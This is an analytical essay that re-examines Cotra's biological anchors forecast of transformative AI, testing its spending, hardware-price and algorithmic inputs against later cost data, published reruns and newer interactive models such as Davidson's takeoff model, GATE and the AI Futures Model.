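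Cotra looked at past megaprojects to set the spending ceiling. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's US output, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme cost about 3.6% over its four peak years. She chose 1% for the computation in a single run. If the whole project costs five times as much as the run, the total is 5% of a year's output, more than either precedent. On the same assumption, a project as large as Manhattan would leave 0.34% for the run, which would delay the base case by two years. One as large as Apollo would leave 0.72%, which would delay it by about seven months.

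### When the ceiling matters

The next table changes the spending inputs one at a time for three compute requirements, with everything else as in the base case.

| Change | 10³¹ FLOP | 10³⁵ FLOP (base case) | 10³⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 2035.5 | 2048.6 | 2061.4 |
| Ceiling of 10% of output | 2035.5 | 2046.3 | 2057.1 |
| Ceiling of 0.1% of output | 2035.7 | 2052.9 | 2065.7 |
| $10 billion run in 2025 | 2032.8 | 2048.6 | 2061.4 |
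| $100 million run in 2025 | 2038.2 | 2049.0 | 2061.4 |
| Spending doubles every year | 2032.5 | 2048.6 | 2061.4 |
| Spending doubles every 4 years | 2038.2 | 2051.7 | 2061.8 |

Raising the spending ceiling tenfold adds at most one order of magnitude of compute, which brings the crossing forward by up to 4.3 years. The full gain requires spending to reach the new ceiling by the crossing, and in the base case it doesn't. Spending passes the old ceiling in 2042 and is still doubling every two years at the crossing in 2046, when it is about 3.5% of output. Raising the ceiling above that level has no further effect on the date.

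Lowering the spending ceiling tenfold delays the base-case date by the full 4.3 years because spending reaches that ceiling in 2035. Unlike the ceiling, the starting budget and the doubling time mainly affect the early date, moving it by about three years in either direction.

The simplified version of the model responds less symmetrically to changes in the spending ceiling when it includes all six anchors and Cotra's caps on algorithmic progress. The higher ceiling moves its median from 2049 to 2046, while the lower one moves it to 2055. By the 2050s, the anchors that matter most to the median have nearly reached their caps, so a developer with a smaller budget has to wait for cheaper hardware.

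### What one training run costs

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated the cost of training 41 models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they were released. They counted the value the hardware lost during training, plus energy. The cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine months. GPT-4 cost $40 million by this measure in 2023. If growth continued at that rate, a training run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027, two years later than Cotra assumed.

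Growth since then has been a little slower. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's estimates and finds that the record cost of a training run rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, or about one doubling a year. That is still twice as fast as Cotra's default for the years after 2025.

The most expensive run with a published estimate from 2025 is xAI's Grok 4. *Grok 4 was one of the most expensive AI models to train* reports Epoch AI's estimate of around $490 million, about half of Cotra's figure. Accounting may explain part of the difference. Cotra started from rental prices, and Cottier and colleagues found that rental prices gave costs about twice as high as their own method.

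The largest known training run listed by Epoch AI is Grok 4's, which used approximately 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra projected that a developer could use 4×10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, so this part of her forecast was very close. The amount on her path has since risen above 10²⁷ FLOP, which no publicly known run has reached.

However, a smaller training run is weak evidence about what a developer could afford. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* points out that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5 even as companies kept building data centers. Kaplan's disclosure that most of the 2026 Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP also shows that developers can choose to improve their methods instead of using more computation.

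If the cost of the largest run grew 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4's $490 million, it would reach the ceiling in 2032, ten years earlier than on the default path. A requirement of 10³¹ FLOP would become affordable in 2032 instead of mid-2035, but the base case would stay at 2048.6.

### Company budgets and total investment

Most of the much larger figures in the news measure something other than the model's input. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the year's capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all AI capital spending will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of US output. That share is three times Cotra's ceiling, but the spending pays for buildings, power connections and chips that serve many companies for years.

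A single developer's computing budget is closer to the spending input but still far too large, because it covers answering users' requests as well as research. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on computation in 2025 and planned to spend $50 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

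Even within research, final training runs take a small share of computation spending. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computation in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went to the final runs behind its released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Two Chinese developers disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and the share that went to final runs was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

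These shares fit only the high end of Cotra's assumption that a project costs 2 to 10 times as much as its final run. OpenAI's ratio is already about ten before salaries, and its $500 million covers several models. If the ratio stays at ten, a project whose final run reaches the 1% ceiling would cost at least 10% of a year's output.

Confusing a company's budget with the cost of a training run affects early dates most. Entering OpenAI's $50 billion budget as the cost of one run in 2026 would make a requirement of 10³¹ FLOP affordable four years earlier, in 2031. Using the purchase price of hardware as the cost of a run is a separate mistake. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the chips and servers used for GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, 20 times the cost of the run itself. The run accounts for only part of that price because OpenAI could keep using the hardware afterwards.

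### Why growth might stop below the ceiling

That ratio also makes the 1% ceiling look demanding. On the default path, a run in 2042 costs about $400 billion. If the run is as short as GPT-4's, it needs hardware worth 10 to 20 times as much, or $4 trillion to $8 trillion, which is 10% to 20% of US output at the time. The multiple depends on whether the $400 billion is a rental price or the hardware's loss of value.

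Investment at today's rate of 3% of output a year would sustain a stock of hardware worth roughly 10% of output, since the hardware loses more than a quarter of its value each year. A developer that used the entire stock for one training run could therefore spend between 0.5% and 1% of output. A developer with a fifth of the stock could spend 0.1% to 0.2%, which would delay transformative AI by three to four years in the base case. Longer runs would allow more spending, but forecasters in a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute noted general agreement that runs of more than a few months are unwise.

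Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips, measured by computing power, at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their computation every year while the world's supply tripled, they would use about 80% of that supply within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production. For their computation to keep quadrupling, total investment would have to more than double each year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

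Such a slowdown would not change Cotra's default path, because affordable computation on that path grows only 1.9-fold a year after 2025. Supply constraints would have to be severe to hold developers below that rate.

People close to the industry disagree about whether money will run out before other inputs do. The Information described capital as the primary bottleneck, citing a cost of up to $50 billion per gigawatt of data center capacity and a possible total of $7 trillion by 2030. Capital spending at five of the largest cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

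The opposing case rests on the financing of Anthropic's expansion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt raised for an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors lent $34.5 billion for chips and about $15 billion for data centers. The chipmaker Broadcom agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying, and most of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest. Investors still lent the remaining $4.5 billion for chips without that protection, at 8.5%.

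This is good evidence that finance won't stop growth in the next few years, but weaker evidence about whether a $400 billion training run could be financed in the 2040s. Anthropic's lenders can expect repayment from customers' fees and can seize the equipment if payments stop, whereas money spent on an unsuccessful training run can't be recovered.

Power seems less likely to limit spending permanently. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) calculated that a 100-day run of 3×10²⁹ FLOP in 2027 would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average of 5.7. Power plants above 3 gigawatts have usually taken around five years to build. But if chips kept becoming 40% more energy-efficient each year until 2048, as the paper assumed for its own projection, the base case's final run of 1.4×10³² FLOP would need about 3 gigawatts. At 20% a year, it would need about 80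 gigawatts, and power could become the binding limit.

### Why the ceiling might rise

Competition gives companies a reason to spend more than past governments did, especially if AI already earns large revenues. Some of the tournament's forecasters thought AI's effect on the economy could raise the spending ceiling almost without limit. Faster growth would also make 1% of output a larger sum.

Governments could also fund large training runs. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Berg and Ho concluded that such a project could complete a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027 if its annual spending matched the Apollo programme's peak share of US output, 0.8%, or about $244 billion. Their estimate assumes ample political support and no war that cuts off the supply of chips.

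The default path reaches that level seven years later, at the start of 2035. Better algorithms would lower the requirement in the meantime, so the project would bring the crossing forward by at most about five years, and only in forecasts that assume a low requirement. It would do little for the base case in the short run. If algorithmic progress halves the requirement every three years, the requirement at the end of 2027 is still 1.6×10³⁴ FLOP, almost five orders of magnitude more than the project could supply. Over the longer run, a government that kept paying for larger runs would have the same effect as a higher spending ceiling, which brings the base-case crossing forward by 2.3 years.

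### Hardware prices

Cotra based her 2.5-year halving time on two conflicting trends. Prices had fallen more slowly between 2008 and 2018 than before, which suggested diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the older, faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through several changes of technology. She also expected a one-time gain of about sixfold from designing chips for deep learning, and considered her forecast most plausible up to about 2040.

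In 2022 she concluded that her starting price for computation had been too high. A newer chip offered two to three times as much computation per dollar, large companies paid a third to a half of the public rental price, and developers were using more of their chips' capacity. She raised her 2025 estimate almost tenfold, from 4×10¹⁷ to 3.8×10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, which would move the base-case forecast more than four years earlier.

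Later records are closer to Cotra's original number. Denain and Wu assumed rental prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour and that training uses 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed, which together imply between 2×10¹⁷ and 8×10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. The estimates for Grok 4 imply 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, which would bring the base case forward by 1.7 years.

Estimates of the trend also vary. Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year for 2023 to 2025 moves the base case to 2044. In 2026 Epoch AI also gave a longer-run figure of about 30% a year, which means a halving time of 2.6 years and a crossing in 2049.3. Cottier and colleagues used 38% a year, which excludes gains from lower-precision arithmetic and gives a crossing in 2046.8. Some of the recent speed may come from the one-time specialization that Cotra expected. If so, extending the recent rate for decades would be a mistake.

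Prices can also rise for a while. The hourly cost of renting a chip rose about 30% in early 2026 as demand exceeded supply. In the model, computation becomes 24% cheaper each year. If its price instead rose 30% in one year and developers never made up the difference, the base-case forecast would move one year later.

A lasting slowdown would push the forecast back much further. If hardware prices halve every 5 years from 2025 onwards instead of every 2.5, hardware contributes 0.06 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.12. Spending still reaches its ceiling in 2042, but after that the three trends together close the gap by only 0.173 orders of magnitude a year, so each order takes 5.8 years instead of 4.3. The base case moves from 2048.6 to 2056.8.

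Unlike a change to the ceiling, this change affects every date. A requirement of 10³¹ FLOP becomes affordable two years later, in 2037.5, and one of 10³⁸ FLOP almost 13 years later, in 2074. In the simplified six-anchor version, the median moves from 2049 to about 2066, twice the delay in the base case, because Cotra's caps leave hardware as the main source of further progress. If a forecaster keeps those caps, the price trend after 2040 matters much more than the spending ceiling. Cotra was less confident in that trend than in any other part of the hardware forecast.

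## Reruns with revised inputs

Between 2022 and 2025, several people put their own values into Cotra's model or its direct successor and published new median dates, ranging from 2028 to the late 2080s. Most of them reported only the total shift from all their changes, so the estimates below for single inputs come from the simplified six-anchor version, which has a median of 2049 with Cotra's defaults.

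### Cotra's 2022 update

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She also raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%. These were her personal estimates, and she didn't present them as the output of a new run. She ranked her reasons for the change by importance but didn't say how many years each one accounted for.

Two of the reasons are changes to inputs. First, Cotra corrected the starting price of computation by nearly a factor of ten, which moves the simplified median from 2049 to 2044. The second change is to horizon length. Her short-horizon anchor had a central value of about 32 subjective seconds, but a language model gets a training signal about once a second. She came to give significant weight to the idea that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain would be enough, which lowers the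 short-horizon requirement by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, to 3×10²⁹ FLOP.

She did not publish the new weight. If it took over the long-horizon anchor's entire 15%, the simplified median would move from 2049 to 2042, and adding the price correction would move it to 2040. The price correction moves the median five years earlier if it is applied before the change in weights, but only two and a half years if applied afterwards, so any division of the ten years between the two changes depends on their order.

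Those two changes could account for Cotra's whole update, although she probably didn't get her numbers that way. The changes give a 69% probability by 2050, while she gave 60%. Readers pointed out that her figures implied a yearly probability of almost 4% in the late 2030s but only 1% in the 2040s. Cotra replied that the spending boom could not last, so the yearly probability should fall once budgets stopped growing quickly, which she expected in the 2040s or 2050s. One reader agreed that growth would slow, but answered that her figures made sense only if she was confident it would slow right around 2040.

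Her top-ranked reason was that she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon produce the more capable model she had first pictured. In her example, the field would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, but AI systems that made its research ten times faster would cut that to one year.

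On Cotra's argument, someone who keeps the 2020 definition should add only a year or so to the 2040 date. That figure depends on the tenfold acceleration, which would shrink ten years of progress to about one. One commenter doubted the acceleration because researchers had recently set records, mostly by applying simple techniques with a lot of computation, on two of the benchmarks Cotra cited. If a shortage of computation for experiments held the acceleration to threefold, the ten years would shrink only to about three and a half.

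The lower bar also affects the inputs. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them, and Cotra thought AI research would be unusually easy to learn with short horizons. She also no longer thought that the first transformative models would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which had been her main argument for long horizons. She still had not seen anyone train that ability with little compute.

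Her remaining reasons were mostly judgments from outside the model. Deep learning had gone two more years without stalling, and progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters expected. She also expected investment and early AI tools to speed up research, a speedup that her fixed trends could not represent. In the other direction, she was surprised that companies had not commercialized language models more vigorously.

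The update did not include a faster measured rate of algorithmic progress, the input that Scott Alexander later blamed for most of the error. A reader asked about this, citing a claim that efficiency was doubling every year.

### What newer scaling laws do to the date

The Chinchilla results, published a few months before the update, raised the data exponent in Cotra's formula from 0.8 to about 1, which pushed her towards later dates. Using Chinchilla's ratio of data to parameters, which requires nine times as much data, moves the simplified median from 2049 to between 2053 and 2054, almost cancelling the price correction.

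Cotra takes the number of parameters from the brain and then estimates how much data a network of that size needs. A discovery about how to train models more efficiently therefore delays the forecast if it raises the data requirement, because more data means more computation. This seems odd, and a commenter objected that a better method can only help developers, since they could still train in the old way. A forecaster who instead fixed the level of performance would find that the new method reaches it with less computation, and would move the date earlier.

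The commenter's objection is good because brains face limits that machines do not. An animal can double its training data only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, so a brain may be larger than a machine with unlimited data would need to be. If so, a forecaster who adopts the new exponent should also reduce the model's size, and the two changes together could move the forecast date earlier or later.

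### Two reruns from 2022 that disagree by fifty years

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn reran Cotra's code, trying to change as little as possible. His best-guess inputs moved the median from about 2052 to about 2036, and a more aggressive set gave 2032. His own forecast, which allowed for wars and other disruptions, was 2041. His table of inputs shows no change to the spending path.

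With his best-guess inputs, the simplified version also gives 2036, so it can show roughly what each change contributed.

| Input | Cotra | Hobbhahn | Simplified median with only this change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's computation per second compared with the brain's | 10 times | about a third | 2040 |
| Weight on lifetime and short-horizon anchors | 25% | 34% | 2045 (all weights changed) |
| Weight on genome and evolution anchors | 20% | 4% | |
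| Algorithmic halving time | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 2047 |
| Hardware price halving time | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2051 |
| All changes together | | | 2036 |

Changing the brain comparison accounts for about nine of the thirteen years, whether this change is made first or last. It cuts the machine's computation per second about thirtyfold, which lowers the neural network requirements by 2.7 orders of magnitude.

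Hobbhahn argued that a network smaller than the human brain could match a person, because people learn under limits on energy and data that machines don't face. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much smaller the network could be, and he noted that tight energy limits could also mean brains are already very efficient.

Faster algorithmic progress accounts for only one and a half to two years of the shift in the forecast. Hobbhahn had good reasons to assume a faster rate, because Cotra's estimate left out better compilers and software libraries, as well as the help that AI systems would give to AI research. But if Cotra's caps on algorithmic improvement stay in place, most anchors soon reach them.

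He later withdrew the one change that had lengthened his timeline, a slower hardware trend based on chips' performance at a higher numerical precision than developers now use for training. Restoring Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time would bring his date forward by only about four months. By December 2023 he thought even his aggressive version was too slow, and his median date for artificial general intelligence was 2030 or earlier.

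Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute did a similar rerun with forecasts from the institute's 2022 tournament. They replaced Cotra's values for hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress with the median answers of 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. They kept her anchors, her weights and the rest of her model. This gave a 35% probability of transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100, which puts the median in the late 2080s.

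The two reruns differ by about half a century because of inputs other than algorithmic progress. The superforecasters' answers implied that algorithmic progress would halve the compute requirement every 1.6 years, which is at the slow end of Hobbhahn's range. But they expected the largest training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024 and the cost to double only every 8.4 years after that. Entered alone, these spending forecasts move the simplified median to 2069. Their 4.1-year halving time for hardware prices, also entered alone, moves it to 2059.

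Hadshar and the institute also checked what would happen if algorithms improved more slowly on general tasks than on the image classification task in the tournament's question. The results barely changed, as one would expect given the caps.

Some of these inputs were out of date almost immediately. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 had already cost $40 million to train in 2023. Hadshar and the institute found it striking that the tournament's forecasts had missed so soon, even though they were newer than Cotra's and covered a shorter period. The forecasters also gave values for particular years, such as 2024 and 2050, so the steady rates in the rerun are inferred from a few points. The superforecasters themselves expected transformative AI at an even later date than the rerun produced.

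### What the 2025 rerun corrected

Tom Davidson's 2023 model extended Cotra's by letting AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. According to Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post, this moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Because Davidson changed the model's structure, the change doesn't correspond to any one of Cotra's inputs.

John Crox reran Davidson's model in 2025, in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*. Davidson's model forecasts when AI could do every task people were paid for in 2020, given a year or less to build the necessary tools, which is a different event from the one Cotra forecasts. Davidson had assumed this would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and the model's standard settings gave a date of around 2040.

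Crox made two corrections. He replaced the growth of effective compute, about 2.5-fold a year, with Epoch AI's measurement of about 12-fold. He also cut the requirement to 2×10³² FLOP. Because he reported the result of each change alone as well as both together, his rerun allows a proper comparison:

| | Requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP | Requirement of 2×10³² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Original growth | 2040 | 2032 |
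| Epoch AI's growth | late 2034 | late 2028 |

Crox wrote that faster growth caused about half of the change. That is true only if growth is revised first, when it accounts for five of the eleven years. If the requirement is lowered first, faster growth brings the date forward by only three years, less than a third of the total. Lowering the requirement accounts for eight years if it comes first and six if it comes second, so it is the larger correction in either order.

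It is also harder to check. Crox estimated that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks (with a range of 1% to 10%) and that their effective compute was around 10²⁷ FLOP. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% automation to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute, and Crox used that relationship to calculate the new requirement. The evidence for the 2.5% was suggestive at best. It came from tests in which models matched researchers given about four hours, and from interviews with researchers who disagreed about how soon automation would come. Crox acknowledged that the true figure might lie outside his range, which would shift the date substantially.

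His headline date of 2030 is an average over scenarios that he built partly by hand, adding slowdowns in spending and research that the model did not produce. The central scenario gave 2027 or 2028, the aggressive one 2026, and the conservative one 2035.

### Was algorithmic progress the largest error?

Davidson's model gives late 2034 when only Epoch AI's numbers are put in. Crox got 2030 by also cutting the requirement 5,000-fold. Alexander relied on Crox's work when he blamed algorithmic progress for Cotra's late date, but he wrote that the model gives 2030 once it has Epoch AI's numbers.

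Alexander says Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, against a measured 10.7-fold, but Cotra's defaults after 2025 imply growth slower than 3.6-fold. Spending grows 1.41-fold a year if it doubles every 2 years, or 1.32-fold with the 2.5-year doubling time that the Forecasting Research Institute lists for her. Computation per dollar grows 1.32-fold, and algorithmic efficiency grows between 1.22-fold and 1.41-fold. Multiplying these rates gives growth in effective compute of between 2.1-fold and 2.6-fold a year. Crox's figure for Davidson, 2.5-fold, is within that range. Elsewhere in the post, Alexander gives 3.6-fold as the measured growth of physical computation alone.

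The share of the forecast error that comes from algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Alexander puts the forecast rate of algorithmic progress at 30% a year and the measured rate at 200%. On a logarithmic scale, that difference accounts for about three quarters of the gap to 10.7-fold if the baseline is 3.6-fold, but only a little over half if it is 2.5-fold. Most of the rest comes from budgets and longer training runs.

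Alexander's conclusion about the date holds up better than his growth figures, but only if algorithmic progress has no cap. In the base case, with a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP, algorithmic progress of threefold a year from 2020 moves the crossing from 2048.6 to 2033. Raising the growth of physical computation to 3.6-fold a year from 2025, with the default algorithms, does not move the crossing, because spending just reaches its ceiling sooner. Making both corrections gives 2031. So Alexander is right that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought a forecast like Cotra's fairly close to the dates people now favour.

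Cotra's own model, however, capped algorithmic progress. With a cap of 1,000-fold, threefold progress brings the base case forward by only a year, and the simplified median moves no earlier than 2047. Her algorithmic forecast was therefore wrong at least as much about the limit as about the rate, and Alexander's post discusses only the rate.

A 2026 reply, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, blames the compute requirement instead. Alexander had defended Cotra's anchors by arguing that the extreme ones cancel out, leaving an average close to the plausible medium-horizon anchor. Giving that anchor all the weight moves the simplified median from 2049 to 2044, which roughly supports him. But according to the reply, a sensible average does not justify a method that also produced absurd estimates. It compares Cotra to an economist whose growth forecast includes both the Second Coming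 and the arrival of generous aliens, and whose errors happen to balance.

Suppose an estimate multiplies five quantities, each wrong by about a factor of two in a random direction. The errors partly offset each other, so the result is typically wrong by a factor of 2^√5, or a little under five. This holds only when every quantity is roughly right. If one of them has no connection to what it is meant to measure, the estimate is unreliable even if the other four are accurate, and averaging it with equally unfounded estimates doesn't help.

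That is a reasonable warning about the anchors, but it does not show that Cotra's estimate of the computation required was too high. Developers can measure growth in computation every year, but they will learn how much transformative AI takes only by building it. Even then, they will know only that the amount they used was enough, and the minimum may be lower.

The reply also discusses the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, for which the biological anchors model has no input. Alexander thought this change was too small to matter over so many orders of magnitude, but according to the reply it caused a large part of the recent speed-up. A commenter there agreed with Alexander, arguing that letting a model compute for longer before it answers soon costs more than hiring a person. A rerun could include the change as either faster algorithmic progress or a lower requirement, and that choice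 would determine which input its effect was attributed to.

### Many corrections give the same date

A rerun made in 2025 or 2026 has an advantage that Cotra lacked, since its author already knows how the first years turned out and which dates now seem reasonable. Alexander notes that 2030 "matches the current vibes". But several quite different corrections to the base case would produce that date:

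| Algorithmic progress from 2020, with no cap | Compute requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26-fold a year (the default) | 9×10²⁸ | 2030 |
| 3-fold a year | 5×10³² | 2030 |
| 5-fold a year | 10³⁵ | 2030 |

The requirements in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of a million. An author who starts from the date can reach it by revising whichever input they already distrusted, so the match is no evidence that they revised the right one. Measurements of algorithmic progress are strong evidence against the top row, at least for existing abilities, but they aren't enough to decide between the other two.

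Someone rerunning the model can steer it towards an expected answer without meaning to. Hobbhahn stressed that he had collected his disagreements before seeing which way they moved the date. In 2022, Cotra described pressures in both directions. Large revisions would make her earlier work look worse, which gave her a reason to move slowly. But most of her friends expected transformative AI soon, and for two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and almost never that they were too short.

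A commenter on Cotra's update suggested testing the model as statisticians do, by fitting it to part of the data and checking it against the rest. Someone could enter only what was known in 2018 and see whether the model correctly predicted 2020. The two reruns from 2022 come close to such a test because their inputs were fixed before the later figures existed. Hobbhahn was right that algorithms were improving faster than Cotra had assumed, but his rate works out at about 1.6-fold a year, well below the threefold that Epoch AI measured. The superforecasters' forecast of slow spending growth was further off. Neither result tests the thirtyfold cut in the brain comparison, which moved Hobbhahn's date the most.

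Cotra has since given a median of about 2031 or 2032, but for a weaker milestone than the transformative AI of the 2020 report. So part of that shift, like part of the 2022 shift, comes from a change in what she is forecasting.

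## Tools for entering other values, and tests that vary all inputs

Readers who disagree with every published rerun can enter their own values in the notebook and spreadsheet Cotra released, or on the interactive websites for several later models. In most of the later models, AI speeds up the research that improves it, which changes how strongly the forecast date depends on each input.

### Cotra's notebook and spreadsheet

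The notebook turns assumptions about brain computation, model size and horizon length into a probability distribution for the 2020 compute requirement. The spreadsheet combines that distribution with the anchor weights and the trends in algorithms, hardware and spending, and gives a probability for each year. A reader can change any of these values or remove an anchor by setting its weight to zero. But the model's structure uses a single value for each trend instead of a range, and includes no feedback from progress in AI to the trends.

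As an example, suppose a reader replaces the hardware price halving time of 2.5 years with the 1.7 years that Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025. The simplified six-anchor version, whose default median is 2049, shows what happens at each step. Take the year 2044:

1. A dollar buys 9×10²⁰ FLOP instead of 8×10¹⁹.
2. The largest budget is still about $430 billion, so the affordable amount rises twelvefold, from 3×10³¹ to 4×10³² FLOP.
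3. The requirements do not change. The medium-horizon anchor's median has fallen to 4×10³¹ FLOP by then, and the probability that training is affordable under that anchor rises from 49% to 63%.
4. After the same calculation for the other anchors, the weighted total rises from 42% to 51%.

The total passes 50% in the second half of 2043, about five years earlier than before. Almost half of the rise in 2044 comes from the medium-horizon anchor. Cotra's spreadsheet starts from a median of 2052, so the same substitution there would probably give a date in the late 2040s.

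### Later interactive models

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) also builds its model around Cotra's comparison of required with affordable compute. It forecasts when AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks, which is a higher bar than Cotra's, so Davidson raised her compute requirements tenfold. This gave a median requirement of about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

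His model adds an input called the effective FLOP gap, which is how much more effective compute it takes to automate all cognitive tasks than to automate 20% of them, with tasks weighted by economic value. His best guess was four orders of magnitude, and he considered anything from one to eight plausible. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced a website where visitors can change the model's inputs and see graphs of the results.

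Epoch AI's Direct Approach, also from 2023, does without biology. As Convergence Analysis explains, it uses neural scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to its training compute. The idea is that a model whose writing nobody can tell from a person's, even over a long text, could do the work that produced such texts. With L and E again standing for the prediction error and its irremovable part, an ideal judge needs about

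n = ln(odds) / (L − E)

tokens to tell the difference. For odds of nine to one and an excess error of 0.001, n is 2,200 tokens. Cutting the excess error to 0.0001 raises it to 22,000, roughly the length of a long scientific paper. The scaling law then gives the compute needed for that error. This is closer to an upper bound than a best estimate, because a model might do the work well while still writing in a recognizable style.

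With Epoch AI's default inputs, the Direct Approach gave a 70% probability of transformative AI by 2050. Replacing some of those inputs with superforecasters' answers from the 2022 tournament lowered this to 38%. With the same answers, the model gave 53% by 2070, but the superforecasters put the probability below 4% when asked directly. Most of their disagreement with the model therefore came from something other than the inputs they had forecast.

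Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a larger model of AI and the world economy, with 35 numerical inputs. Its default requirement of 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP is a rough central value from Cotra's distribution. Users don't enter a spending ceiling, because the model calculates the investment that makes households best off over time. With the default inputs, it immediately assigns 20% of world output to AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic.

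Epoch AI recommends GATE for studying how the parts of the economy interact, and warns against reading its dates as precise forecasts. The software searches for the best investment path by trial and improvement, and for some inputs it settles on a wrong answer, so Epoch AI suggests changing the inputs slightly to see whether a surprising result persists. One version of Epoch AI's documentation describes an interactive playground for entering other values, but another version does not mention one.

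The newest of these tools is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will far surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks. It ties progress to METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model can complete. Visitors to its website can change how fast that horizon doubles, whether later doublings get easier or harder, and the horizon required to fully automate coding.

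| Model | Source of the requirement | Main inputs a user can change | Built into the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | All six anchors | Anchor weights and distributions, algorithms, hardware, spending | Trends that AI cannot speed up |
| Davidson, 2023 | Cotra's distribution, raised tenfold | Requirement, effective FLOP gap, returns to research, growth of investment | No shortage of data, no delay before deployment |
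| Direct Approach, 2023 | Scaling laws for text | Spending and algorithmic progress | Indistinguishable text as the test of ability |
| GATE, 2025 | One value from Cotra's distribution | Requirement, returns to research, technological limits, economic inputs | Investment chosen to benefit households |
| AI Futures Model, 2025 | Length of coding tasks | Growth of the time horizon, horizon needed to automate coding | Task length as the measure of progress |

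Only Cotra's tools let a reader change the anchors directly. In GATE and Davidson's playground, a reader who doubts the evolution anchor has to work out how that doubt should change a single number. The Direct Approach and the AI Futures Model do not use the anchors.

### When AI speeds up its own development

Davidson and GATE make the speed of progress depend on research. In GATE, the growth rate of software efficiency is

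g = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

where S is software efficiency, I is research spending and θ is a constant that matches the formula to current growth. The exponent φ sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ sets how much additional research helps. The ratio λ/φ, called the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles in the long run when research spending doubles once. Davidson estimated it at about 1.25 for software and 5 for hardware, using cumulative spending.

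AI enters the formula by doing some of the research. If it automates half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles the output of each task as long as the AI systems keep up. More generally, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies research output by at least 1/(1 − x). Running more AI systems raises output further, until the remaining human tasks limit it. Davidson's best guess for that upper limit is 1/(1 − x)³. Automating 20% of research would therefore multiply output by 1.25 to about 2, and automating half would multiply it by 2 to 8.

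The algorithmic rate now depends on how capable AI already is, so it changes from year to year and the waiting-time formula no longer works. A simple replacement divides the wait into two stages. Let G be the whole gap in orders of magnitude and v the pace without AI's help. If AI makes the last g orders pass m times as fast, the wait is

t = (G − g)/v + g/(mv)

Davidson's simulations suggest that automation speeds up the stage from 20% to 100% by a factor of about 2.5. The next table applies that figure to the last four orders of magnitude in the base case, including the slowdown at the spending ceiling. It assumes that AI speeds up all three trends equally, which is generous for spending.

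| Input | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 2048.6 | 2040.7 |
| Compute requirement ten times larger | 4.3 years later | 3.3 years later |
| Algorithmic halving time of 2 years instead of 3 | 5.1 years earlier | 3.1 years earlier |
| Speed-up over the last 6 orders instead of 4 | no change | 3.2 years earlier |
| Speed-up over the last 2 orders instead of 4 | no change | 3.2 years later |

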